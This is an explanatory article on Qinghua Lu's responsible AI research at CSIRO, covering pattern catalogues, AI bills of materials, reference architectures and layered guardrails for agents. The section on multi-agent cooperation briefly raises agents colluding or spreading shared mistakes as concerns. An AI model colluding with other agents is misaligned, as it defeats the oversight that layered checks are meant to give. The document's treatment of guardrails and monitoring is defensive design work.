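# Qinghua Lu on responsible AI pattern catalogues and AI agent design

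## Who is Qinghua Lu, and what problem does her work address?

Qinghua Lu is a software architecture researcher at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. She studies responsible AI, which means developing and using AI so that it benefits people and society while keeping its risks low. Governments and companies have published many sets of ethical principles for AI, and Lu tries to turn them into practices that engineering teams can carry out. She does this mainly through patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems.

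CSIRO's current staff profile, *Dr Qinghua Lu*, lists her as a senior principal research scientist and leader of the Software Systems research group, with more than 200 papers and a seat on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Most of her work is collaborative, and one regular co-author, Liming Zhu, is a research director at Data61, CSIRO's data and digital arm.

### Career

Lu began research in 2009 as a doctoral student at the University of New South Wales and NICTA, a research centre that became part of Data61 in 2015. She finished the doctorate in 2013, according to the author biographies in InformIT's *Jon Whittle*. Her field was software architecture, the study of a system's components and how they connect.

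From 2016 she designed software that runs on blockchains, ledgers that many parties keep jointly so that nobody has to trust a single owner. She told Donnellan (2022) that the project she was proudest of was one to accredit hydrogen for Australia's new hydrogen industry. Her team wrote up its blockchain designs as patterns and put them on a website in 2020. By mid-2022 the site drew about 1,000 visitors a month, she said in CSIRO's *AI you can trust, thanks to new reusable guidelines* (2022). So she had already used this method when she turned to responsible AI, also in 2020. In 2022 she was leading Data61's Software Engineering for AI team and its Responsible AI science team.

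### What a pattern is

Lo, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Architectural Patterns for the Design of Federated Learning Systems*, define an architectural pattern as a reusable solution to a recurring problem in a given context of software design. They describe every pattern in the same form: the context, the problem, the "forces" (competing considerations for the designer), the solution, its good and bad consequences, related patterns, and known uses (evidence that someone has applied the solution in the real world). Unlike a rule, a pattern leaves the choice to the designer, who can see the solution's drawbacks and who else has tried it.

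The paper is an early example of Lu and her collaborators applying patterns to AI. Sin Kit Lo was the lead author and Lu the second. Federated learning, which Google introduced in 2016, trains one model across many devices without pooling their data. For example, a phone keyboard maker might want a model that predicts the next word without collecting what people type. A central server sends an initial model to the phones. Each phone trains it on its own typing and returns only the changes to the model. The server combines these changes into a new version and sends it out, and the cycle repeats until further rounds barely change the model.

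This protects what people type but creates engineering problems. People type differently, so the combined model may be inaccurate. Phones drop out halfway or send bad updates, and the whole system depends on one server. Lo and Lu's team collected fourteen patterns for these problems: three for managing devices, four for managing models, three for training and four for combining the results.

The simplest of them is the client registry, a record on the server of every device that has taken part, with its identity, connection times and computing resources. It helps the operator find failed or dishonest devices. It also requires extra storage and communication, and it weakens the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect, since connection times can reveal how someone uses a phone. Known uses include IBM's federated learning software and a Siemens industrial system.

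Lo and colleagues found their patterns in a systematic review of 231 papers, 22 later papers and 22 real-world applications. Some patterns have more support than others. Secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic methods for protecting the updates while the server combines them, appeared in 31 of the reviewed papers and three applications. The incentive registry, which records what each device contributes and rewards its owner, appeared in 18 reviewed papers and no applications. Six of the fourteen patterns had no real-world application among their sources.

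In *FLRA* (2021), Lo, Lu and colleagues then arranged the patterns into a reference architecture, a template that shows the components of a type of system and how they connect. Some components are mandatory, such as the one that starts a training job and the one that combines the updates. The patterns are optional, and a designer adds them for particular needs. The team checked the design against the literature, industrial systems and its own project experience, which were largely the same sources it had used to build the design. *Decision Models for Selecting Federated Learning Architecture Patterns* (2022) added a guide to choosing patterns based on requirements, which was also checked against existing architectures.

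### Eight principles and a gap

For responsible AI in general, Lu's team needed a list of what a system has to achieve. It mostly uses the government's. Data61 had written the discussion paper that opened a national consultation in April 2019, as CSIRO (2019) announced, and the Australian Government's *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019) followed in November. There are eight, all voluntary:

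- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: the system does people, society and the environment some good.
- Human-centred values: it respects human rights, diversity and personal autonomy.
- Fairness: it is inclusive and accessible, and does not discriminate unfairly.
- Privacy protection and security: it upholds privacy rights and keeps data secure.
- Reliability and safety: it does what its makers intended.
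- Transparency and explainability: people can find out when an AI system is dealing with them or significantly affecting them, and can understand what it does.
- Contestability: people whom it significantly affects have a timely way to challenge its use or its results.
- Accountability: the people responsible for each phase of the system's life are identifiable and answer for the outcomes, and humans can oversee it.

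The Australian Government now writes about the eight principles in the past tense. Its *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) instead has six practices, including deciding who is accountable and maintaining human control, though the government says the new guidance still aligns with the principles.

A developer cannot build a system from such a list. Contestability, for example, requires a way to challenge a result, but the principle doesn't specify who receives the challenge, whether the system must be able to redo the decision, or how to test the arrangement before launch. In *AI and Ethics*, a book chapter that Lu co-wrote, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021) counted nearly a hundred sets of principles and guidelines and found them all hard to put into practice.

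A second body of research focuses on algorithms, turning a principle into a mathematical property and then designing a model that has it. One such property is differential privacy, which adds noise to the computation so that the trained model doesn't depend much on any one person's data. Another is demographic parity, a fairness measure that requires a model to give favourable results to every group at the same rate. Zhu and colleagues object that this approach covers only the few principles that can be quantified. People without mathematical training struggle to follow the guarantees, and the methods have little connection to how teams gather requirements and design systems.

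They also argue that an AI system that finds its own way to a goal cannot be completely specified, because nobody can list every side effect in advance. A guarantee that the system meets its specification therefore doesn't cover the side effects nobody listed, so the team has to keep checking after release. They also distinguish trustworthiness, which is how the system really behaves, from trust, which is a person's estimate of that behaviour. People can trust a system too much or too little, so a team needs both a sound system and evidence that the people concerned can follow.

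### What 21 scientists and engineers did

Three researchers with backgrounds in machine learning, software engineering and AI ethics interviewed 21 CSIRO scientists and engineers between February and April 2021 to find out how practitioners coped. Ten interviewees worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water. Twelve led a team or group. Each received a summary of the eight principles, picked the three or four that mattered most in their work, and talked about them for 22 to 59 minutes.

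*Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) and *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) report the same interviews. The first sorts the answers by stage of development, and the second by ethics principle. The dates, job titles, gender split and interview lengths match, and many of the same quotations appear in both. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses the interviews again, so agreement among the three papers is not independent corroboration.

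Reliability and safety came up most often, in 19 of the 21 interviews. Interviewees took it to mean accurate and reproducible results, and some designed their systems to fail safely. But their control ended when they handed a system over. One had built a tool that made recommendations using criteria the client had accepted, and the client then decided on other grounds. Another said a system's performance ten years on was "not under our control".

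Transparency and explainability came up in 18 interviews, but most interviewees talked only about explainability. Some teams had accepted slightly worse performance to get a model they could explain. But one interviewee said that teams often don't publish their code, because tidying it up costs money and releasing it usually lowers its commercial value.

Practice was best developed for privacy and security (17 interviews). Teams carried out privacy impact assessments, aggregated their data or avoided personal data, and some suggested federated learning. One team still had to check its footage by hand to make sure no person appeared in any frame. Lu and colleagues criticise the assessments as "done-once-and-forget", because a team completes one at a single step while a system that learns from new data keeps changing.

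The other principles got less attention and much less engineering. On accountability (13 interviews), teams kept logs and version histories but disagreed about whether the developer, the user or both should answer for a bad outcome. Wellbeing (11) was a reason to take on a project, such as forecasting grass yields, but seldom became a verifiable requirement. On fairness (10), people rebalanced their data by dropping or reweighting samples. One called dropping them "very crude", since the discarded samples might hold the variation that matters. Another defended deliberately narrowing medical data to find a signal at all, and leaving the question of whether it held for other groups until later.

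Contestability came up in eight interviews, mostly as a user's ability to overrule the system. In one clinical project, doctors could send a patient for review even if the model had not flagged the patient as high risk. This gives the doctor a say, but the principle is meant for the people a decision affects. Human-centred values came up in only three interviews, largely about projects that Indigenous groups had helped create. Because interviewees chose their own topics, all these counts show what people thought relevant to their work, not how well they complied.

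When two principles conflicted, developers usually followed one and overrode the other. For example, aggregating records protects privacy but can make the data less reliable for training. Lu and colleagues would have preferred teams to consult stakeholders on such choices, but found little discussion of how to do it.

Lu and her colleagues believe their findings from CSIRO apply to most AI development teams, though they acknowledge that their interviewees may not represent the wider community. That caveat is easier to defend than the belief, because nobody in the sample worked for a company that sells AI products and most worked on research projects focused on the model. This may partly explain the habit of losing sight of a system after handover.

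The same paper contains Lu's first answer, a new pattern template. Like the federated learning form, it lists each pattern's benefits, drawbacks and known uses. It also states who would use the pattern, whom it affects and the development stage where it applies, and rates its relevance to each of the eight principles. An early entry, the decision mode switcher, lets a person override or reverse the AI's decisions or shut the AI off. Its known uses include Tesla's Autopilot and Waymo's driverless cars, and its drawbacks include extra development work and limited use where a system must react almost instantly.

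### The 2022 roadmap

After an earlier study of 21 people, Lu, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 159 published studies in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022). They kept only papers that offered a concrete solution and left out high-level frameworks. For this review, they sorted the solutions by seven principles adapted from a Harvard study instead of the eight Australian principles. The paper won a distinguished paper award from the Association for Computing Machinery.

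Its central argument is that work on responsible AI should cover the whole system, not just the model. An AI system also has ordinary software that collects data, shows results to people and acts on them, and the combination can behave in ways that no single part does. The model's decisions change what the other components do and therefore what data they collect, and those data train the next model. A team that tests only the model for fairness can miss these effects. Many safeguards are also outside the model, such as a kill switch, a fallback that undoes an action, or an "ethical black box" that records sensor data, internal states and decisions so that investigators can later work out who was responsible.

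Lu and colleagues therefore divide the field into three parts. Governance ranges from industry-wide regulation and outside audits, to ethics committees inside organisations, to the make-up of a single team. Process covers development from first requirements to daily operation, with practices such as writing acceptance tests for each principle or releasing a new version to a small group of users first. The system part consists of techniques and design patterns that architects can build into the product.

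Each part needs more research. For governance, Lu and her co-authors want mechanisms tied to particular stakeholders and stages of development, better communication between software engineers and other specialists, and teaching on responsible AI from school onwards. For process, they want to combine experimental model-building with ordinary software development and find ways to state ethical requirements precisely. They also want teams to monitor outcomes (whether the system brings its intended benefit and behaves properly), while most monitoring covers only outputs such as accuracy.

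The review shows that people have proposed many solutions, but it does not test whether they work. The team's own tables describe the continuous validator, which keeps checking a running system against ethical measures, and the ethical sandbox, which isolates an untrusted AI component, as hard to use for risks that are hard to quantify. Lu and Zhu had made a similar complaint about algorithms. Patterns such as the kill switch avoid this problem because they need no measure of ethics to be useful.

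The roadmap's last item on the design of whole systems is the trade-offs between principles. Lu and colleagues call there for a catalogue of patterns to guide the people who have to make these trade-offs. An early version of their own catalogue, the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue, was online by June 2022.

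## What is in the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue, and what supports it?

The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue is a collection of practices for governing, developing and designing AI systems. CSIRO's *RAI Pattern Catalogue* compares it to a deck of instructional cards, one for each pattern. The cards are online, and Lu, Zhu and colleagues explain how they made them in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2023), on which Lu is the lead author.

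### How the team built it

The 2022 roadmap drew on published research. For the catalogue, the team ran a multivocal literature review, a systematic review that also covers documents by companies, governments and other practitioners. They searched five academic search engines and Google for material available by 31 July 2022. Titles had to combine a word for AI, a word for responsibility and a word for a solution, such as "tool" or "process". Most of the responsibility words came from Australia's eight principles. The team left out papers that only discussed principles or only dealt with algorithms, and found others by following citations from well-known papers. They ended up with 205 academic items and 69 from practitioners. Each company counted as one item, so Microsoft's 13 tools were counted together.

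One researcher screened the studies, and a second checked a random sample of those selected. If the sample came only from selected studies, as the wording suggests, the second researcher could not have caught papers that the first had wrongly left out. The paper also gives no figure for how often the two agreed.

The team then grouped similar solutions into patterns. For example, several papers used federated learning to protect privacy, so "federated learner" became a pattern. Some known uses came from the reviewed material, but the team found others through an extra manual search for examples of patterns it had already decided to include. Lu and colleagues cite the sources behind many patterns but, unlike the earlier federated learning study, don't count them, so a reader can't easily see which patterns have the most support.

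### The 55 patterns

The paper describes 55 patterns in three groups.

| Group | Level, stage or layer | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Industry | 8 | Regulation, trust mark |
| Governance | Organisation | 8 | Ethics committee, ethics training |
| Governance | Team | 8 | Diverse team, fault tree analysis |
| Process | Requirements | 4 | Checking whether AI suits the problem |
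| Process | Design | 5 | Simulating the system's ethical effects |
| Process | Implementation | 3 | Restricting access to a model |
| Process | Testing | 2 | Ethical acceptance testing |
| Process | Operation | 3 | Releasing new versions gradually |
| Product | Supply chain | 4 | Bill of materials registry |
| Product | System | 3 | AI mode switcher |
| Product | Operation infrastructure | 7 | Ethical black box |

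The groups follow the roadmap's three parts, with the system part now called "product". The product group's layers are the supply chain that produces the components, the deployed system, and the infrastructure that monitors it.

A team can use several patterns in sequence. It might start with an ethical user story, a short statement of what somebody wants from the system. It then turns the story into a requirement with a pass mark, tests the system against it before release, and installs the continuous validator. The weak point is turning the story into a requirement. Lu and colleagues advise teams to revise or remove any ethical requirement that nobody can verify, but they also say that principles such as human-centred values are hard to measure. A team that followed this advice strictly could end up with no requirements for those principles.

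The number of patterns varies between versions. *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the total as 63 but lists 62. That list has seven more product patterns than the catalogue paper, all for fairness, privacy or explainability. The online version, CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, has the same 24 governance patterns as the paper, some with new names (the ethics committee is now a "RAI risk committee"). It adds two groups of product patterns, one for interaction between humans and AI and one for particular principles, so it has more than 55 patterns. CSIRO has also mapped the catalogue to the EU's AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI.

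### One card in full: the AI mode switcher

CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* is a fuller version of the decision mode switcher from the team's 2021 paper. Its first fields classify it as a product pattern that aims for trust and trustworthiness. Architects and developers would use it, and it affects operators, consumers, and people who use AI to make decisions. CSIRO lists human-centred values, privacy and security, and contestability as the relevant principles.

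The context is human autonomy, and the problem is how to let people turn a system's AI on and off when they need to. The basic solution is a switch, which lets the person running the system decide when to use AI so that the designer doesn't have to settle this in advance. CSIRO suggests other controls alongside it. In critical situations, a human expert can approve or override a decision before the system acts on it. A fallback can undo a decision afterwards, and a guard can keep the AI off outside the conditions it was designed for. Users and operators can also report bad decisions through a complaints channel.

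The benefits are more trust and more control for users. One drawback is that the system's performance then depends heavily on its non-AI components. The card also repeats the 2021 warning about systems that have to react almost instantly, and adds that they may work badly if somebody keeps switching the AI on and off. One related pattern is the digital twin, a simulation fed with live data, which can predict a problem and warn the user to switch the AI off. The known uses now include Tesla, Waymo and a Baidu minibus whose attendant can take over by braking.

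The link to contestability is weak, as it was in the clinical project that let doctors overrule the model. The catalogue has a separate category for people affected by someone else's AI-assisted decision, such as loan applicants, but this card does not cover them. The known uses are all vehicles, and they show that a person can take over but not how often people do so in time.

### Bills of materials

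A bill of materials is a list of a product's parts. The catalogue includes it as both a governance pattern and a product pattern, because managers have to require such lists and software has to store them.

The governance card, CSIRO's *RAI Bill of Materials*, addresses the problem of trusting the supply chain when organisations assemble AI systems from other companies' components, as they often do. The solution is a list of each component's name, version, supplier and dependencies, along with the author and time of the record. The card is meant for management teams, applies at every stage of development and is marked as relevant to all eight principles. With such a list, an organisation can quickly check whether it uses a component with a known vulnerability. But someone has to keep the list up to date, and its accuracy depends on the tool that produces it. The known uses are Dependency-Track,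 which checks components for known vulnerabilities, and two standard formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. CSIRO describes all three as tools or formats for software in general, so they don't show that anyone keeps such a list for AI.

The product pattern is a registry that holds these records and can also include documents about each model and dataset. Lu and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that keeps its registry on a blockchain and can look up who supplied a vehicle's navigation component.

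The team also studied whether people use software bills of materials in practice, in work led by Boming Xia with Lu as fourth author. For *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials*, Xia, Bi and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 practitioners, condensed their views into 26 statements and asked 65 other people to rate them. About 83% agreed that third-party components currently come without a bill of materials, and 88% agreed that organisations don't produce one for all their software. By contrast, a Linux Foundation report had found that 90% of organisations had started or planned work on them. The survey measured opinions rather than adoption, and it excluded people who were unfamiliar with the subject, so actual use may be even lower.

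Accuracy was another worry, as 13 of the 17 interviewees said that nobody reliably validates the lists. One described how a release engineer might alter a list at the last minute so that the customer would accept the product. Of the respondents, 48% thought that AI software needs a different kind of list, and 25% did not. Xia and colleagues think it does, because an AI bill of materials also has to record which versions of the data, model, code and settings belong together. Since these versions change often, the researchers suggest recording them in a separate registry instead of rewriting the whole list each time.

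Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in Software Supply Chains*, then designed a way to share the lists, aimed at vendors who don't want to reveal everything and buyers who fear tampering. It works as follows:

1. An oversight authority, such as a government agency, vets a software vendor and gives it a digital credential.
2. The vendor writes a bill of materials and keeps it on its own servers. On a blockchain, it publishes a signed credential linked to the list by a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list.
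3. A buyer checks the signature and makes sure that both credentials are still valid.
4. If the authority confirms that a vendor has falsified a list, it can penalise the vendor or withdraw its credential.

The vendor can show the whole list, show part of it, or only answer a single question about it. Suppose version 2 of a component has a serious flaw and the vendor uses version 1. The vendor could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, to prove that version 2 is not on the list.

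Xia and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on a simulated network. Transactions took 13.7 seconds on average to confirm, and the system handled 37 to 40 per second. That is probably fast enough for lists that change with each software release. They don't report testing the zero-knowledge proofs, and they accept that requiring a blockchain may put people off. The prototype handled only lists for ordinary software. For AI, they propose adding known risks and restrictions on use to the lists, and recording a new list whenever the model changes.

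The design has a more basic limit. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2024) points out that two existing tools can show that nobody has altered a list, but not that the list matches the software. The same is true of a blockchain, so a false list signed by an approved vendor will pass every check until somebody reports it.

Work by other researchers suggests that adoption is still a problem. In *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders* (2023), only 84 of 150 survey responses indicated familiarity with software bills of materials. SPDX and CycloneDX now have fields for AI, but *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes their use as limited and attributes this to low awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping lists current. Automation may reduce that manual work. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that generates the lists. In preliminary tests on eight projects, it filled in structured fields accurately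 but had more difficulty with free text.

### What a known use proves

The catalogue's main evidence that its patterns work in practice is their known uses, which show only that somebody has adopted a practice or offers a tool for it, not that it reduced harm. Lu and colleagues don't compare systems with and without a given pattern.

Many of the examples also come from outside AI. The paper cites the US board that investigates air accidents as an example of independent oversight. Its examples of fault tree analysis, which traces how small failures combine into a large one, are a missile launch system from 1962 and Boeing's aircraft. These methods have a long record in safety engineering, which is a good reason to try them on AI, but it is much less clear whether they can also catch an unfair decision.

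Other examples barely fit their patterns. The incentive registry is meant to record rewards for an AI system's ethical behaviour, but one of its two known uses is a scheme to reward academics for open research. The paper's entry for the global view auditor, which compares data from several AI systems to resolve conflicts between them, lists no product or organisation that uses one.

Lu and colleagues argue that a catalogue is still needed because the alternatives leave too much out. Of the 40 responsible AI tools they list from Microsoft, Google, IBM, Meta and Amazon, only two address contestability, one addresses accountability, and none addresses human-centred values or wellbeing. Checklists and guidebooks raise more of the issues but leave practitioners to find their own solutions. In an opinion article for CEDA, an Australian economic think tank, Zhu adds that people who promote best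 practices as good for everyone omit the drawbacks that a pattern records.

This is a good argument for the catalogue as a list of options, but a team with a limited budget also needs to know which options work. Lu and colleagues left that for future work, saying they planned to test the catalogue's utility, usability and effectiveness in industrial projects.

### The book

*Responsible AI*, which Lu and Zhu wrote with Jon Whittle and Xiwei Xu, expands the catalogue into a book for practitioners. The publisher, Addison-Wesley, dates it to February 2024. About 120 pages cover the three groups of patterns. The book also has a reference architecture that combines product patterns into one design, and a chapter on techniques for fairness, privacy and explainability.

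Two of its chapters are company case studies. One covers the telecommunications company Telstra, including how it assesses the risks of its AI and what it has learned from doing so. The other covers an independent ethical audit of Reejig, whose AI helps organisations recruit and manage staff. An outside audit is better evidence than a known use because somebody has examined the system. But this one covers a single product, and the chapter also presents Reejig's own approach and outlook. Another chapter gives guidelines for diversity and inclusion in AI.

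### A chatbot for financial services

The 2023 chatbot paper is the team's most detailed worked example. Lu wrote it with CSIRO colleagues and co-authors at the bank Westpac and the software company Atlassian. They went through the development of a financial services chatbot on IBM's Watson Assistant, looked for risks at six stages and recommended patterns for each. They recommend a risk assessment at every stage, along with other patterns:

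- Planning: The team collects ethical user stories, for example from an Indigenous customer who wants answers in both English and an Indigenous language. It then turns them into requirements that it can verify.
- Conversation design: Subject experts write the answers and often the sample questions too, since call centre logs are hard to get. The paper recommends a diverse group of experts, ethics training, and an interface that tells customers when AI has generated a response.
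- Implementation: The AI mode switcher becomes an approval step, so that developers review every setting suggested by machine learning before it goes live. A shared registry links each version of the conversation design to the matching settings.
- Testing: Testers check the test cases themselves for ethical problems, then test whether the chatbot meets its ethical requirements.
- Deployment: The chatbot goes to a small group of users first, and the organisation informs regulators and customers in a standard format.
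- Monitoring: An ethical black box records conversations for experts or independent auditors to review.

The exercise also produced two new patterns, blind testing and k-fold cross-validation. K-fold cross-validation is a standard machine learning method that splits the data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. The paper doesn't explain how either pattern would reveal an ethical problem.

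Lu and her co-authors conclude that the case shows that the catalogue is useful. It does show that a team can find relevant patterns for every stage of a realistic project. But the paper only recommends these patterns. It doesn't report what happened when a bank applied them, or measure any effect on bias, errors, complaints or cost.

The paper opens with ChatGPT, but its own example is an older kind of chatbot, which matches a customer's question to a prepared one and returns an answer that a person wrote. The catalogue is dated too, since its literature search ended four months before ChatGPT came out. This matters little for patterns such as ethics committees or staff training, but none of the 55 patterns is specifically about invented answers, malicious prompts or models that use outside tools. The team later wrote a separate catalogue for agents, systems that use a large model to plan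 steps and carry them out with tools.

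## How does her team propose to design, guard and test AI agents?

The agents in this later work are built on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Users only have to give an agent a goal, instead of prompting each step as they would with a chatbot, so developers can't list in advance everything the agent will do. Lu and her colleagues have worked on this problem since 2023, again using patterns and reference architectures.

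### Decisions that come first

*A Taxonomy of Foundation Model based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) sorts the choices an architect faces at the start. The team found 810 studies that cite the 2021 Stanford paper that introduced the term "foundation model", and kept 72.

One major choice is whose model to use. An organisation that uses an outside provider's model pays only usage fees and may get more accurate results, but it can't inspect the model and may not know what happens to its data. Training a "sovereign" model in-house gives full control but costs far more. An organisation can also adapt an existing model by putting examples in the prompt, fine-tuning its parameters on labelled data, or training a smaller model to imitate it. It can also use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a database of internal documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt.

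Designers also choose how much to leave to the agent. Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent, splits a goal into tasks and carries them out by itself, whereas a hybrid agent asks the user to confirm the plan. According to the taxonomy, a fully autonomous agent may misunderstand what the user wants.

Risk controls can be in the model or in the system around it. A model's developer can train it on human feedback or ask experts to attack it, as OpenAI did with more than 50. A company that rents the model can do little of this, so it depends mostly on system-level controls such as guardrails, which check or change what goes into or comes out of a model or agent while it runs. Most of the team's later work on agents is about the system around the model.

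### From a goal to an action

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Generative AI*, present a reference architecture for agents, based mainly on a review of 57 studies. An earlier paper, *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model based Systems* (2023), covered such systems in general. An agent that follows the newer template works like this:

1. **Goal:** The agent takes the goal from what the user types, or infers it from screen recordings, mouse clicks or gestures. Once the user confirms the goal, a generator writes a prompt with the necessary constraints.
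2. **Memory:** Short-term memory is whatever fits in the model's context window, the text it can take in at once. Older events and knowledge go into long-term memory, and the agent has to retrieve them before the model can use them.
3. **Planning:** The model breaks the goal into steps. The agent itself, another agent or a person can criticise the plan, and the agent then revises it.
4. **Execution:** A task executor carries out the steps while a monitor tracks them. The agent can look for tools and other agents in a registry or on the web, or create new ones.

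The design places responsible AI plug-ins around these steps. Guardrails can check the user's input, retrieved data, intermediate steps, tool calls and the final output. A black box recorder keeps the inputs and outputs of every component as evidence, and a risk assessor monitors the agent continuously. An explainer gives reasons for the agent's results, although Lu and colleagues admit that these are hard to verify. The agent can also check a tool's AI bill of materials and refuse to run the tool if its origin is doubtful.

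The team evaluated the template by mapping two existing agents onto it. MetaGPT has agents play different roles in a software project, and HuggingGPT picks specialised AI models for the parts of a task. Lu and colleagues conclude that the template is complete and usable, but the exercise shows only that the parts of two agents fit into it. Neither agent had all the safety parts. The comparison lists guardrails only for MetaGPT, where they are constraints on each agent's role, and a black box recorder only for HuggingGPT.

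### The 18 agent patterns

*Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) describes 18 of the template's solutions in the team's usual pattern format. Yue Liu was the lead author and Lu was the third. The catalogue is based on the same 57 studies and a further search for known uses.

| Function | Patterns | Some recorded drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Passive goal creator, proactive goal creator, prompt/response optimiser | Capturing the user's surroundings adds cost |
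| Adding knowledge | Retrieval-augmented generation | The database needs upkeep |
| Querying the model | One-shot, incremental | One query may oversimplify, and several cost more |
| Planning | Single-path, multi-path | A single path is inflexible, and several need more communication |
| Reflection | Self-reflection, cross-reflection, human reflection | An agent may judge its own work badly |
| Cooperation | Voting, roles, debate | Some agents may dominate a vote |
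| Guardrails | Multimodal guardrails | Their decisions can be hard to explain |
| Tools | Tool/agent registry, agent adapter | A registry can be a single point of failure |
| Evaluation | Agent evaluator | Results depend on the test cases |

Reflection matters because errors build up over a long plan. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan succeeds only about 60% of the time.

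Liu and colleagues add a decision model, a chart that compares alternative patterns. For example, an agent planning a trip could query its underlying model once for a full itinerary, which is fast and cheap, or query it at every step, so that it knows whether a hotel is free before it chooses a flight. They recommend one query when the budget is tight and several when the task needs more context and more reliable reasoning. The chart doesn't show how much each extra query improves accuracy. They acknowledge that most of the benefits and drawbacks in the catalogue still need measures.

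The team has used some of the patterns itself. Its Universal Task Assistant, which helps people use mobile apps, has a proactive goal creator that reads the phone's screen. Prompt Sapper, a tool for building AI services, uses a passive goal creator, a prompt optimiser and a registry.

### When agents make the same mistakes

The catalogue presents cooperation as a way to get better answers than a single agent can give. This works best when the agents make different mistakes, but a study the catalogue lists as a known use suggests they may not. AI voters based on GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 tended to make uniform choices among 24 urban projects, while human voters had more varied preferences.

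Debate seems the cooperation pattern most likely to spread one agent's mistake to the others. Agents in a debate read each other's answers and sometimes share a memory, and Liu and colleagues count adapting to other agents as a benefit. Voting carries less of this risk if agents can't see each other's work beforehand. Dividing work by role limits what each agent needs to see, but a reviewer must still see the work it checks. Liu and colleagues mention collusion and correlated failures as concerns for systems with several agents, but list neither among these patterns' drawbacks, which include cost, privacy and concentrated voting power.

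### Guardrails in layers

In *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety*, Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 studies to classify guardrails for agents. They list 14 qualities that matter when designing a guardrail, including privacy, fairness and how easily it transfers to another agent. A guardrail can check the prompt, intermediate results or final results. It can also check parts of the agent, such as its goals, memory, plans and tools.

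The paper then lists 13 actions and maps them to these targets. A guardrail might filter personal data out of a prompt, validate a plan with an external checker, or flag an unusual transaction for a person to review. It might also isolate a compromised component or go back to an earlier step. Some rules allow no exceptions, and others depend on context. Fixed rules suit stable, well-understood risks but can miss new ones. Machine-learning guardrails adapt better but need more data and computing power.

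The architecture combines these checks using the Swiss cheese model from accident research. Each safeguard has gaps, like the holes in a slice of cheese, and harm gets through only where the gaps line up. Shamsujjoha and colleagues say the gaps are in different places, so one layer often catches what another misses.

How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose that there are three layers and each misses 10% of an agent's failures:

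- If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of failures, or 10 in 10,000.
- If they all miss the same failures, 10% get through, or 1,000 in 10,000.
- Suppose instead that the second layer misses half of what gets past the first, and the third misses half of what remains. Then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% get through, which is 25 times the independent figure.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggests layers of safeguards that are "independent and overlapping". It helps that the team's layers check different things, but if the same language model writes the plan, approves it and reviews the result, one misunderstanding could get through all three steps. A partial remedy in the agent reference architecture is to use different foundation models for the agent's reasoning. A fixed rule or a restricted password would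 differ even more from the model it guards than another model would.

Shamsujjoha and colleagues say that validating their design in operation is outside their paper's scope, so they don't measure how often the layers miss failures or how often several layers miss the same one. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper that cites their design, calls for an architecture with probabilistic guarantees. Such guarantees would require these measurements.

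### Testing the agent and its design

Liu and colleagues describe an evaluation framework, proposed by Boming Xia, Lu and others, that separates tests of a whole AI system from tests of its components. An agent can fail even if its model and tools each pass their own tests, so it needs both kinds of test. *Evaluation-Driven Development and Operations of LLM Agents* (2024) proposes that developers test the greatest risks first and keep testing after release. They would use the results to adjust the running agent immediately and to redesign it over the longer term.

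*AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to evaluate an agent's architecture. It adapts an established method in which stakeholders test a design against concrete scenarios. An agent may assemble different steps and tools for every request, so the architect can't review them all in advance. Lu and colleagues argue that guardrails therefore become the architect's main means of control.

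Evaluators first establish the agent's goals, the rules that apply to it and the qualities it needs. They then write scenarios, rank them, and look for weaknesses and trade-offs in the design. After release they monitor risks and update the scenarios. The paper supplies 11 general scenarios to start from, each covering one quality, such as accuracy, safety or contestability. Each scenario states who or what triggers an event, what happens, under what conditions, which parts of the agent it involves, how the agent should respond, and how to measure the response.

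The team tried the method on Luna, an assistant that gives Australian tax professionals advice with references to the law. In one scenario, a professional disputes Luna's advice on pension contributions. Luna should record the objection and send it to tax experts, who should resolve every such case within 48 hours. The review led to changes including a memory for feedback, logging across all components, and privacy guardrails that cover more than the user's prompt. The team rejected other ideas, such as generating several prompts for each question, because of the cost.

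The case shows that the method can find gaps in a design, but not that Luna improved. The paper's percentages, such as 95% accuracy, are targets, and the paper reports no measurements from before or after the changes. Two of its authors work for Empathetic AI, the company behind Luna. The evaluators chose seven of the 11 qualities and left out security and safety. The ability to challenge the system again went to the professional using it, although the Australian standard the evaluators consulted calls for a way for people affected by AI to challenge it.

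Lu's recent work puts more emphasis on checking. CSIRO lists a 2026 article in IEEE Software in which she and three other researchers call for "verification-first" engineering of agents. Her keynote at the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering was about the move from systems centred on ordinary software to those centred on "AIware", or software built around AI. Her 2025 book with Len Bass, Ingo Weber and Liming Zhu, *Engineering AI Systems*, covers architecture and DevOps, the practice of combining software development with daily operation.

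### The gym-booking assistant

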